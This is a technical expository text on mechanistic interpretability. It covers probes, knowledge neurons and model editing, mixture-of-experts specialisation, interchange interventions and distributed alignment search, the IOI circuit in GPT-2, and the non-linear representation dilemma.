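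Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat that control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

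Even if a probe passes its control, that doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them. For example, a probe might detect whether a word has an even number of letters, because the activations identify the word, even if no later layer uses that fact. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the activations.

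### Feed-forward layers as memories

The best-known attempt to locate a described part in language models concerns memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, started by writing a feed-forward layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is the vector for one token and f is the layer's nonlinear function. Each neuron has one row of K, its *key*, and one row of V, its *value*. The better x matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to its output.

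Any feed-forward layer fits this equation, so Geva and colleagues looked at what the keys and values of a trained 16-layer model had learned. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 snippets of training text that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for patterns that at least three snippets shared. Every key had at least one pattern, and the average key had 3.6. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". The upper layers had more keys for topics, such as television shows.

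If a key and its value form a memory, the value should make the model more likely to predict the word that came next in the text that activates the key. Geva and colleagues tested this by multiplying each value by the model's final matrix, which gives a score for every possible next word. In the first ten layers, the top-scoring word almost never matched the next word of the key's top snippet. In the upper layers, it matched in up to 3.5% of cases. Random guessing would match only 0.0004% of the time, so the connection is real, but most neurons fail this strict test.

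The layer uses many memory entries at once rather than looking up just one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it.

### Knowledge neurons

According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Damai Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2022 that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is located in two to five feed-forward neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*. To find these neurons, they gradually raised one neuron's activation at a time from zero to its normal value and added up the effects on the probability of the right answer. Setting the neurons they found to zero made the right answer less likely.

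That is weaker evidence than it sounds. For a single neuron, the sum in the search equals how much the right answer's probability falls when the neuron is set to zero, so the researchers had chosen the neurons for the same effect they then observed. The finding that the probabilities of other words hardly changed is more informative. The small number of neurons is also partly a choice. When Niu and colleagues ran this kind of search, they adjusted a threshold until between two and five neurons remained.

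Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar instead of facts, in Google's early language model BERT. They used 1,000 test sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. The search found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". It located grammar about as precisely as facts, and in the same upper layers. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But it affected "scattered" too, which is not a plural word but tends to come before plural nouns. They concluded that the neurons reflect which words occur together, not a rule of grammar.

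The neurons also have a limited effect on the model's output. Suppressing them changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of the grammar sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing the knowledge neurons produced the desired new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, is far more reliable. It changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, and in Niu and colleagues' tests the edited model gave the new answer at least 96% of the time. However, the changes didn't carry over to closely related sentences. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it said that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, but still said that people with "tooth pain"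 should see a dentist. Niu and colleagues argue that the layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

The Rome example is not entirely convincing, because a model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is Canada's capital" as separate memories, so changing one would not change the other. The toothache example is harder to dismiss, at least for anyone who thinks the edit replaced a piece of medical knowledge.

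Geva and colleagues' more modest version of the metaphor has held up better. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the keys and values as ready-made features and concludes that they are nearly as easy to interpret as features that researchers must train an autoencoder to find.

### Does a successful edit show where something is?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by *causal tracing*. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, so that the model could no longer answer correctly. Then they restored the original activations at one token, over a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. With "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring the activations at a particular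 token and layers brings "Seattle" back, those activations presumably carry the information.

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well editing that layer would work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this by editing each of 652 facts at nine different layers. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

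Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change in one layer can override what several others have contributed. If so, tracing may well show where the information is during a run without showing where a change would alter the answer.

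Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more troubling case. They used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthfulness" vector at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most people would take this as good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

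But the simple vector was not the best possible edit. When Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads, editing the random heads worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction to particular heads. They then tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits were just as effective. None of those five heads had scored well with the probe. So a successful edit shows that a place can influence the behaviour, but many other places may influence it too. Anyone who uses editing to support a claim about location should at least try equally good edits elsewhere.

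Researchers still interpret this evidence differently. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) describes ROME and its successor MEMIT as strong evidence that local changes can edit some kinds of knowledge, but raises the question of whether this holds for anything besides facts. This view is compatible with Wang and Veitch's results, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the knowledge was stored only where the edit was made.

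The problem is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location in advance. They divided a set of invented people into six groups, set aside some of the weights in two language models, and assigned each group a random 5% of those weights. They then trained the models on the people's personal details, letting each group's details change only that group's weights. Finally, they applied three existing methods for making a model forget such details.

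The method that was best at suppressing email addresses scored only 0.515 for changing the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method that could change only the right weights scored 0.915. It was also the hardest to undo with further training, except on phone and licence numbers, where the best existing method was equally robust. Knowing the right location therefore seems to help, at least when there is one. But the right weights in this test were scattered at random, which is an unusual kind of location, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary training may not confine a memory to any particular place.

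### Do built-in experts have subjects?

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the designers build in separate modules from the start. Each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, typically between 8 and 128. A *router* scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The design does not require experts to specialize in subjects such as medicine or mathematics, although their name suggests that they might.

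In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested the idea with features from sparse autoencoders. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, generated a description of each feature, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If each expert had a single subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. Twenty features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a smaller model, OLMoE. An expert for medicine might reasonably cover two or three clusters, such as anatomy and drugs, but is unlikely to cover 11.

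Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why an expert might handle unrelated topics. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere less with each other, as in superposition. Second, training usually rewards the router for using all experts equally, so if a batch of training text contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found more specialisation by looking at the neurons inside the experts. In six models, they ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the output on text of a given type, such as medicine, code or Chinese, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different types and roughly 6% expected by chance.

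These specialised neurons are spread unevenly over experts that also process other types of text. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons specific to one type. As a group, those experts' share of that type's tokens was 4 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of other types' tokens, depending on the model. So experts process some types of text more than others, but they don't each have their own type. This fits Lasy and colleagues' finding that an expert's features are somewhat more related to each other than random features are.

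A text's format, as well as its subject, can affect which parts of a network respond to it. Zhou and colleagues found that writing tasks and multiple-choice questions on the same material shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, against more than 60% for two samples in the same format. An expert that seems to specialise in medicine might therefore be responding partly to exam questions. An expert that receives few tokens can also look specialised by chance, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares each expert with a simulated one that receives random tokens.

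### Modules in ordinary networks

Ordinary networks have no router, so researchers who want to measure their modularity first have to find the modules. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2020) learned masks that pick out the weights for a particular function, while Stephen Casper and colleagues (2022) looked for clusters of densely connected neurons in the network's graph. Researchers still have to test what a cluster does, since a module should matter a lot for one job and little for others.

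The evidence from language models is mixed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove particular capabilities, which suggests that some skills are fairly separable. But Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, who looked at passages a model had memorised word for word and found that the neurons that seemed responsible for one passage were largely the same as those for others. Both findings could be right, since a model might have separate parts for broad skills but store individual memories in shared neurons.

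## Testing the part by swapping its contents

An interchange intervention can test whether a described part is where a probe suggests it is. Researchers run the network on one input, called the *base*, and replace some of its activations with the corresponding ones from a second input, the *source*. If the description is right about what these activations hold, the network's answer should change exactly as the description predicts.

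In one task, a network receives four objects, a, b, c and d, and must determine whether (a = b) has the same truth value as (c = d). The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural description is that the network works out the left and right comparisons, then checks whether they agree. On the base input A, A, B, C, the left comparison is true and the right one is false, so the answer is false. On the source input D, E, F, F, the left comparison is false and the right one is true, so the answer is also false. If the left comparison from the source replaces the one in the base run, both comparisons are false, and under this description the answer must change to true. Both inputs give false on their own, so the network cannot produce the right answer by copying it from either one.

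### What has to match

To state the test formally, researchers write the description as a *causal graph*, which has a node for each value and arrows showing which values determine which others. Here a and b determine the left comparison, c and d determine the right one, and the two comparisons determine the answer. An *alignment map*, τ, says which activations stand for which node and translates them into that node's value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define a description as a *causal abstraction* of a network if, for every input x and every intervention i,

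τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), τ(i)),

where N is the network and A is the algorithm in the description. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, and nobody can try every intervention. In practice, researchers try n pairs of inputs and count how often the final answers match. If N(b, s) is the network's answer on base b after a swap from source s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, the interchange intervention accuracy is

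IIA = (1/n) Σ [N(bₖ, sₖ) = A(bₖ, sₖ)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a researcher swaps the left comparison in ten pairs. In five of them, the source's left comparison equals the base's, so the answer should stay the same. In the other five, which include the example above, the answer should flip.

| The answer should | Swaps | Matches at the suspected place | Matches at an irrelevant place |
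|---|---|---|---|
| stay the same | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| flip | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| IIA | | 8/10 = 80% | 5/10 = 50% |

An IIA of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because swapping activations that have nothing to do with the task would score 50%. Those swaps would never change the answer, which is the correct result for five of the ten pairs. Random guessing would also average 50%. In the five pairs where the answer should change, the suspected place got only three right. The baseline depends on how the researcher picks the pairs. If the answer should change in all ten, swapping irrelevant activations scores 0%.

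A perfect score for the left comparison would also not test the right one. Méloux and colleagues define IIA separately for each variable, and only a perfect score on every variable means that the interventions have the same effects in the network and in the algorithm.

### Learning where to swap

The simplest alignment map assigns each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two neurons hold

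h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs. Now take p from the source (1, 1) and insert it into the base (0, 1), so that the answer should become true. If h₁ stands for p, the swap combines the source's h₁ of 0.60 with the base's h₂ of 0.94. The total is −0.26, so the network wrongly answers "false".

The network keeps p and q apart, but its weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mix of the two. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. The total is 0.08, and the network correctly answers "true".

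In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation, to bring the network's answers after swaps closer to those the algorithm predicts. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns the number.

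Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a three-layer network that had learned the four-object task perfectly. For the algorithm with two comparisons, searching through groups of neurons gave an IIA of at most 60%, while DAS reached 100% in the first layer. The DAS score fell to about 50% in the third layer, perhaps because the network had by then merged the comparisons into an answer. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves everything else to the last step, also solves the task, but it scored close to 50% in every layer. The swaps therefore distinguished two descriptions that ordinary testing could not. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that trained the rotation.

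A learned map can also find structure that the network never learned. In untrained networks, DAS could not raise IIA above 50% when the network was small, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. These results used only rotations as maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative when the maps are unrestricted.

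Even when activations have a perfect IIA for a variable, it takes further swaps to tell whether they hold the variable itself or the inputs used to compute it. Geiger and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, where the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found activations with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second". A second search within those activations found the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. So the network had stored the two words there and compared them later. The same check on the four-object network gave an IIA of about 51%, which suggests that this network had computed the comparison and discarded the objects.

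### Swapping whatever should not matter

A description also predicts which changes should make no difference. If one part of the network holds only whether a equals b, its activations on A, A should be interchangeable with those on G, G. *Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes all such replacements throughout the network. For each part, it picks a random input that should give that part the same value according to the description, and uses the activations from that input. Activations that the description treats as irrelevant can come from any input. If the network's performance drops, the description has left out something that affects performance.

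Causal scrubbing can give a wrong description a perfect score. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example by Scheurer and colleagues in which a part of the network holds 1/x but the description says it holds x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so every replacement the description allows leaves the network unchanged. IIA cannot detect the mistake either. Palumbo and colleagues point out that requiring a linear translation between activations and the description's values would expose the mistake, because a straight line cannot match the curve 1/x at more than two points.

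### The standard case

Researchers who develop such tests often try them on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. They call the circuit's task *indirect object identification* (IOI) because the model must name the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues claim that four "S-Inhibition Heads" connect the heads that detect the repeated name to the Name Mover Heads.

Wang and colleagues found these connections with *path patching*, which swaps what one head sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. The replacement is what the head sends when the names in the sentence are changed to three unrelated ones. They first looked for heads that directly affected the output, and found the Name Movers. Then they looked for heads that affected it through the Name Movers' queries, and so on back towards the input. They also found two heads that make the model less likely to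 output the name they attend to. They speculate that these "Negative Name Mover Heads" stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the name to avoid ("John") or its position ("the second name"). Using sentences in which these two signals disagreed, they found that both matter, but position matters more. They then tested the heads that detect repetition in the same way. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit gap fell by at least 88% as much as when they replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs. Using outputs from sentences with another name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

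If the model relies on repetition as described, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which GPT-2 gave the wrong name the higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence was about John, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, though as they admit, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They did not work out what the feed-forward layers contribute, or why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

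Later checks support the outline but suggest a less neat division of labour among the heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for the position signal in the residual stream at the last word. IIA rose from about 11% before layer 8 to about 70% after it (counting layers from zero), which fits the circuit, since two S-Inhibition Heads are in that layer. But each head in the layer scored 0% alone, those two together scored less than 20%, and it took all twelve heads to reach the full score.

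The size of a circuit also depends partly on how much of the model's performance the researcher requires it to reproduce. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automatic search for an IOI circuit needed many more connections to reproduce nearly all of a model's performance than to reproduce 85–90% of it. Researchers should therefore report this requirement along with the circuit's size. GPT-2 seldom gets IOI sentences wrong, so a circuit can match its average performance without making the same mistakes. For this reason, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain errors too.

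### Choosing what to put in

Different replacements can be valid tests of different claims. Using a sentence with three unrelated names removes both the repetition and its position, while using one with the same two names in the opposite order changes only the position. An attention head that passes on positions would look important in both tests, but a head that passes on the name itself would look important only in the first.

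The strength of a swap also matters, particularly where other heads compensate. Eight backup heads take over when researchers ablate the Name Movers. Only four of them normally behave much like Name Movers, and one seems to track the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with *dropout*, which disables random parts of the network.

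Some of the apparent repair might occur because a Negative Name Mover has less to counteract. If it counteracts whatever the Name Movers write, its effect will shrink when they stop writing, so the output will fall by less than expected even though no other head has taken over their role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies this effect by swapping two Name Movers at strengths from a quarter to four times that of a normal swap. A half-strength swap cancels their preference for one name, and a full-strength swap reverses it. A head that steadily counteracts the Name Movers should respond in proportion to the swap's strength across this range, while a true backup should become active only when something is missing.

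Backup pathways can also hide mistakes in a description. Palumbo and colleagues imagine two parts that do the same job, and a description that is wrong about both. If a researcher replaces one part at a time with what the description says it computes, the other part still does the job, so the description passes both tests. Replacing both together would reveal the mistakes, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

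### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed at a place that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply copies its input x. It has three hidden units, which hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third unit both varies with x and affects the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*.

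If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the diagonal direction between the first two units instead changes the base's hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so this swap also produces the correct output, as it would for any pair of numbers. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and swapping along the diagonal converts this difference into activity in the second unit, which is never active in normal use.

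Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position signal in layer 8, once among the neurons of the feed-forward layer and once in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that feed-forward layer. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated each swap after removing the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. They measured the percentage by which each swap shrank the gap between the two names' logits. Above 100%, the wrong name overtakes the right one on average.

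| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the model give the right answer, but swapping a single direction within it removed almost half the gap. That would be very odd if the layer normally carried the signal. In the residual stream, the swap still worked without the ignored part, as it should if the stream carries the signal.

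This may also explain why, as Hase and colleagues reported, editing a fact often works at layers where tracing doesn't find it. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME-style edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it can create a pathway through a layer that never stored the fact.

### Was it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, disagreed with calling this an "interpretability illusion". They argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can make a good direction look bad. In the copying network, the direction of the third unit splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they swap 5 into 1 along only the second part, the network outputs 1.8 instead of 5.

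However, they get this result only because the second part is shorter than length 1. A swap is supposed to replace everything along a line, which requires a vector of length 1, so Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the second part to that length. With rescaling, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the problem disappears, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make it worse. But the diagonal direction also passes the rescaled check. The copying network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same second part, and the check doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

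Their broader point, which is harder to answer, is that activations normally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation may well include some of that variation. Rotating the hidden units of the copying network can even make the diagonal the "working" unit in place of the original third unit. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the copying network, but reply that in a transformer the same rotation would have to mix the feed-forward neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. So the disagreement is partly about whether the boundaries that engineers drew should count when deciding where a computation happens.

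Wu and colleagues also deny that DAS found anything in the feed-forward layer. Only 4.2% of answers flipped, while the model gets more than 90% of answers right and other work with DAS has reached an IIA of around 85%. They add that a reduction in the logit gap can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components that each removed half the gap would together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' results for single heads support this argument. Each head in layer 8 had an IIA of 0%, but the heads jointly carry the position signal, so a low IIA doesn't show that a component contributes nothing.

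In their test on facts rather than names, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may produce only that one answer, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This is good advice, but it would not have exposed the diagonal in the copying network, because that diagonal works for every input. It would help to compare the result with a swap of the whole component, and to check whether the swap produces activations that never occur normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such activations as a general problem. A pathway that is inactive on all ordinary inputs is not evidence for a description of what the network does on those inputs.

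### Checking every step

With IIA and causal scrubbing, researchers judge a description by the network's final output. Palumbo and colleagues want researchers to compare the intermediate values too. They treat the network and the description as two programs with the same number of steps, and require one translation from activations to the description's values and another from those values back to activations. They then propose four tests, which they call axioms.

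| | One step alone | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Do the intermediate values match? | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Does the output survive if the description's result replaces the network's? | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The right-hand column is necessary because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, then the whole description is wrong on half of all inputs. Each test gives an error rate, which Palumbo and colleagues report as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

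They tried the tests on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and up to five variables. According to their description, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then check the formula against the 32 possible assignments of true and false to the variables. If any of these neurons is active, the model classifies the formula as one that can be true.

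The description of what the neurons do has two versions. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The complicated version uses a decision tree for each neuron, because some assignments make a neuron less active.

| Error rate | Simple version | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' activity | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final output | 0.29% | 1.28% |

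The simple version is considerably worse at describing the neurons but slightly better at predicting the answer, so anyone who looked only at outputs would choose it.

The translations can also affect the result. Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to an artificially high level when turning the description's values back into activations. Without this boost, replacing the neurons' activity with the description's values changed the output on 13.5% of formulas for the simple version and 24.9% for the decision trees. They also tested the Fourier account of modular addition, which matched perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the second step never matched. The network and description were the same in both comparisons, so a low error rate is hard to interpret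 without knowing what counted as a match.

### How many swaps are enough?

Even a well-designed test gives only an estimate, because researchers try a limited number of swaps. For n randomly chosen swaps, a standard formula says that with 95% confidence the true IIA is within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. For the ten swaps earlier, this gives 80% plus or minus 43 percentage points, which doesn't even exclude the 50% that irrelevant activations would score. A thousand swaps reduce the margin to 4.3 points.

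The formula assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. But people often look at the results as they come in and stop when they seem good enough, which makes lucky results more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. In one version, each possible value of the true score has an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against that value on every new swap. If the value is correct, its gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty dollars, so the researcher can rule out any value whose gambler does.

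Asiaee applied this method to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the IOI task. The test restored these heads' normal activations in a run on an altered prompt and measured how much of the normal logit gap returned. The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% on average. Establishing that the true value was at least 90% took 102 trials, compared with 1,875 for a more conservative method. Restoring only three Name Movers recovered 96.4%. This high figure is weaker evidence for the whole circuit than it seems, because restoring the last heads in a chain can restore the answer no matter how the earlier heads work.

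Researchers using this method must also state which swaps their claim covers, because agreement measured on one set of swaps can give a misleading impression of how faithful a simplified network is. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, swapping each hidden unit with a fixed probability. One version, which kept half of the 512 units in a layer, agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when the probability was 10%, but only 68.9% of the time when it was 50%. None of the simplified versions could be shown to reach 90% agreement at the higher probability.

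Researchers can also test swaps that seem likely to fail more often than others, as long as they give those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. This helps find failures, but confirming a high score can take more trials, in one case 131 instead of 64. Researchers who compare many circuits and report the best need a further correction, since that circuit may have scored well by luck.

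Asiaee states that these guarantees cover the measured score, not the description. In the copying network, swaps along the dormant direction would succeed every time, and more trials would only narrow the interval around 100%.

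## Ruling out descriptions that would fit anything

An IIA of 100% is evidence for a description only if wrong descriptions would have scored lower. How wrong descriptions score depends largely on the alignment map. Distributed alignment search tries only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task.

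### Why an unrestricted map always works

The proof requires different inputs to have different activations at every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input. It also requires that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activations from which the rest of the network would produce that answer. The remaining assumptions are that the network has room for the algorithm's variables and that someone could in principle number all the inputs, as they could with sentences or digital images.

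These assumptions seem reasonable for language models. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct if it calculates with exact numbers. Some language models can never rank certain tokens first, which would violate the assumption about answers, but this appears to be rare.

The four-object task can illustrate the proof. Suppose we number all the inputs, and the base is again A, A, B, C, now number 12, and the source is again D, E, F, F, now number 40. In a layer with two units, the alignment map turns each pair of activations into a pair of codes, the first of which is supposed to stand for the left comparison. An unrestricted map can use the input's number for both codes, which gives (12, 12) for the base and (40, 40) for the source. The first code then determines the left comparison, since anyone who knows the input is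 number 40 can look up whether its first two objects match.

Swapping the first code produces (40, 12). No input has this pair of codes, so whoever builds the map can make it translate back to any activations. The algorithm's answer after the swap is "true", so they can choose activations from which the later layers output "true". The same method works for every other pair of inputs, because each answer has a continuous region of activations and there are always unused ones left to choose.

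The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is now 100%, but the map is now a table of the correct answer for every pair of inputs. The network only has to be able to produce each answer, so a table for a different algorithm would also reach 100%. A rotation of a small layer has far too few adjustable numbers to store such a table.

### Flexible maps in random networks

The proof doesn't establish whether training could find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps and made them more flexible by adding layers or units. The maps have to be reversible because the swapped codes must turn back into activations.

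On the four-object task, rotations gave lower IIA in the network's third layer than in its first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. This difference seemed to show where the network held the two comparisons. With flexible maps, however, IIA was close to 100% in every layer.

Flexible maps also made it harder to tell rival algorithms apart. The formula "(p and q) or (q and r)" is equivalent to "q and (p or r)", so a network could solve it by first computing "p and q" and "q and r" separately, or by first computing "p or r" and then combining the result with q. With rotations, the algorithm that uses "p or r" scored higher, and the other's score fell to around 50% in later layers. With flexible maps, both had almost perfect scores.

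Training had limits, even with flexible maps. On the four-object task, the algorithm that stores only the first object still scored around 50%. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps got more than 99% of those same swaps right, but with 1.28 million swaps it never exceeded 55%, probably because it was too small to store a table of that size.

The more worrying results are from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about the task. The theorem doesn't cover them, since it assumes a network that solves the task. But in the first layer of a random network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% on the four-object task in the best of five runs. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

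Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary-and-John task with Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. The algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. In models with random weights, flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% on every saved copy, including those from before that step. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

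In the main tests, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names they had never seen, they found no good map for the random model. For the trained model, flexible maps still scored 100% and rotations did reasonably well. So the 100% scores in random models apparently depended on memorising something about particular names.

### How complex may the map be?

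Researchers who allow only rotations will miss any variable that the network stores in a more complicated way. If they allow every map, all descriptions pass. Between these extremes, a more complex map generally gives a higher score, and there is no accepted principle for deciding how complex a map to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A similar problem had arisen with probes, and researchers proposed several solutions besides control tasks but never settled on one.

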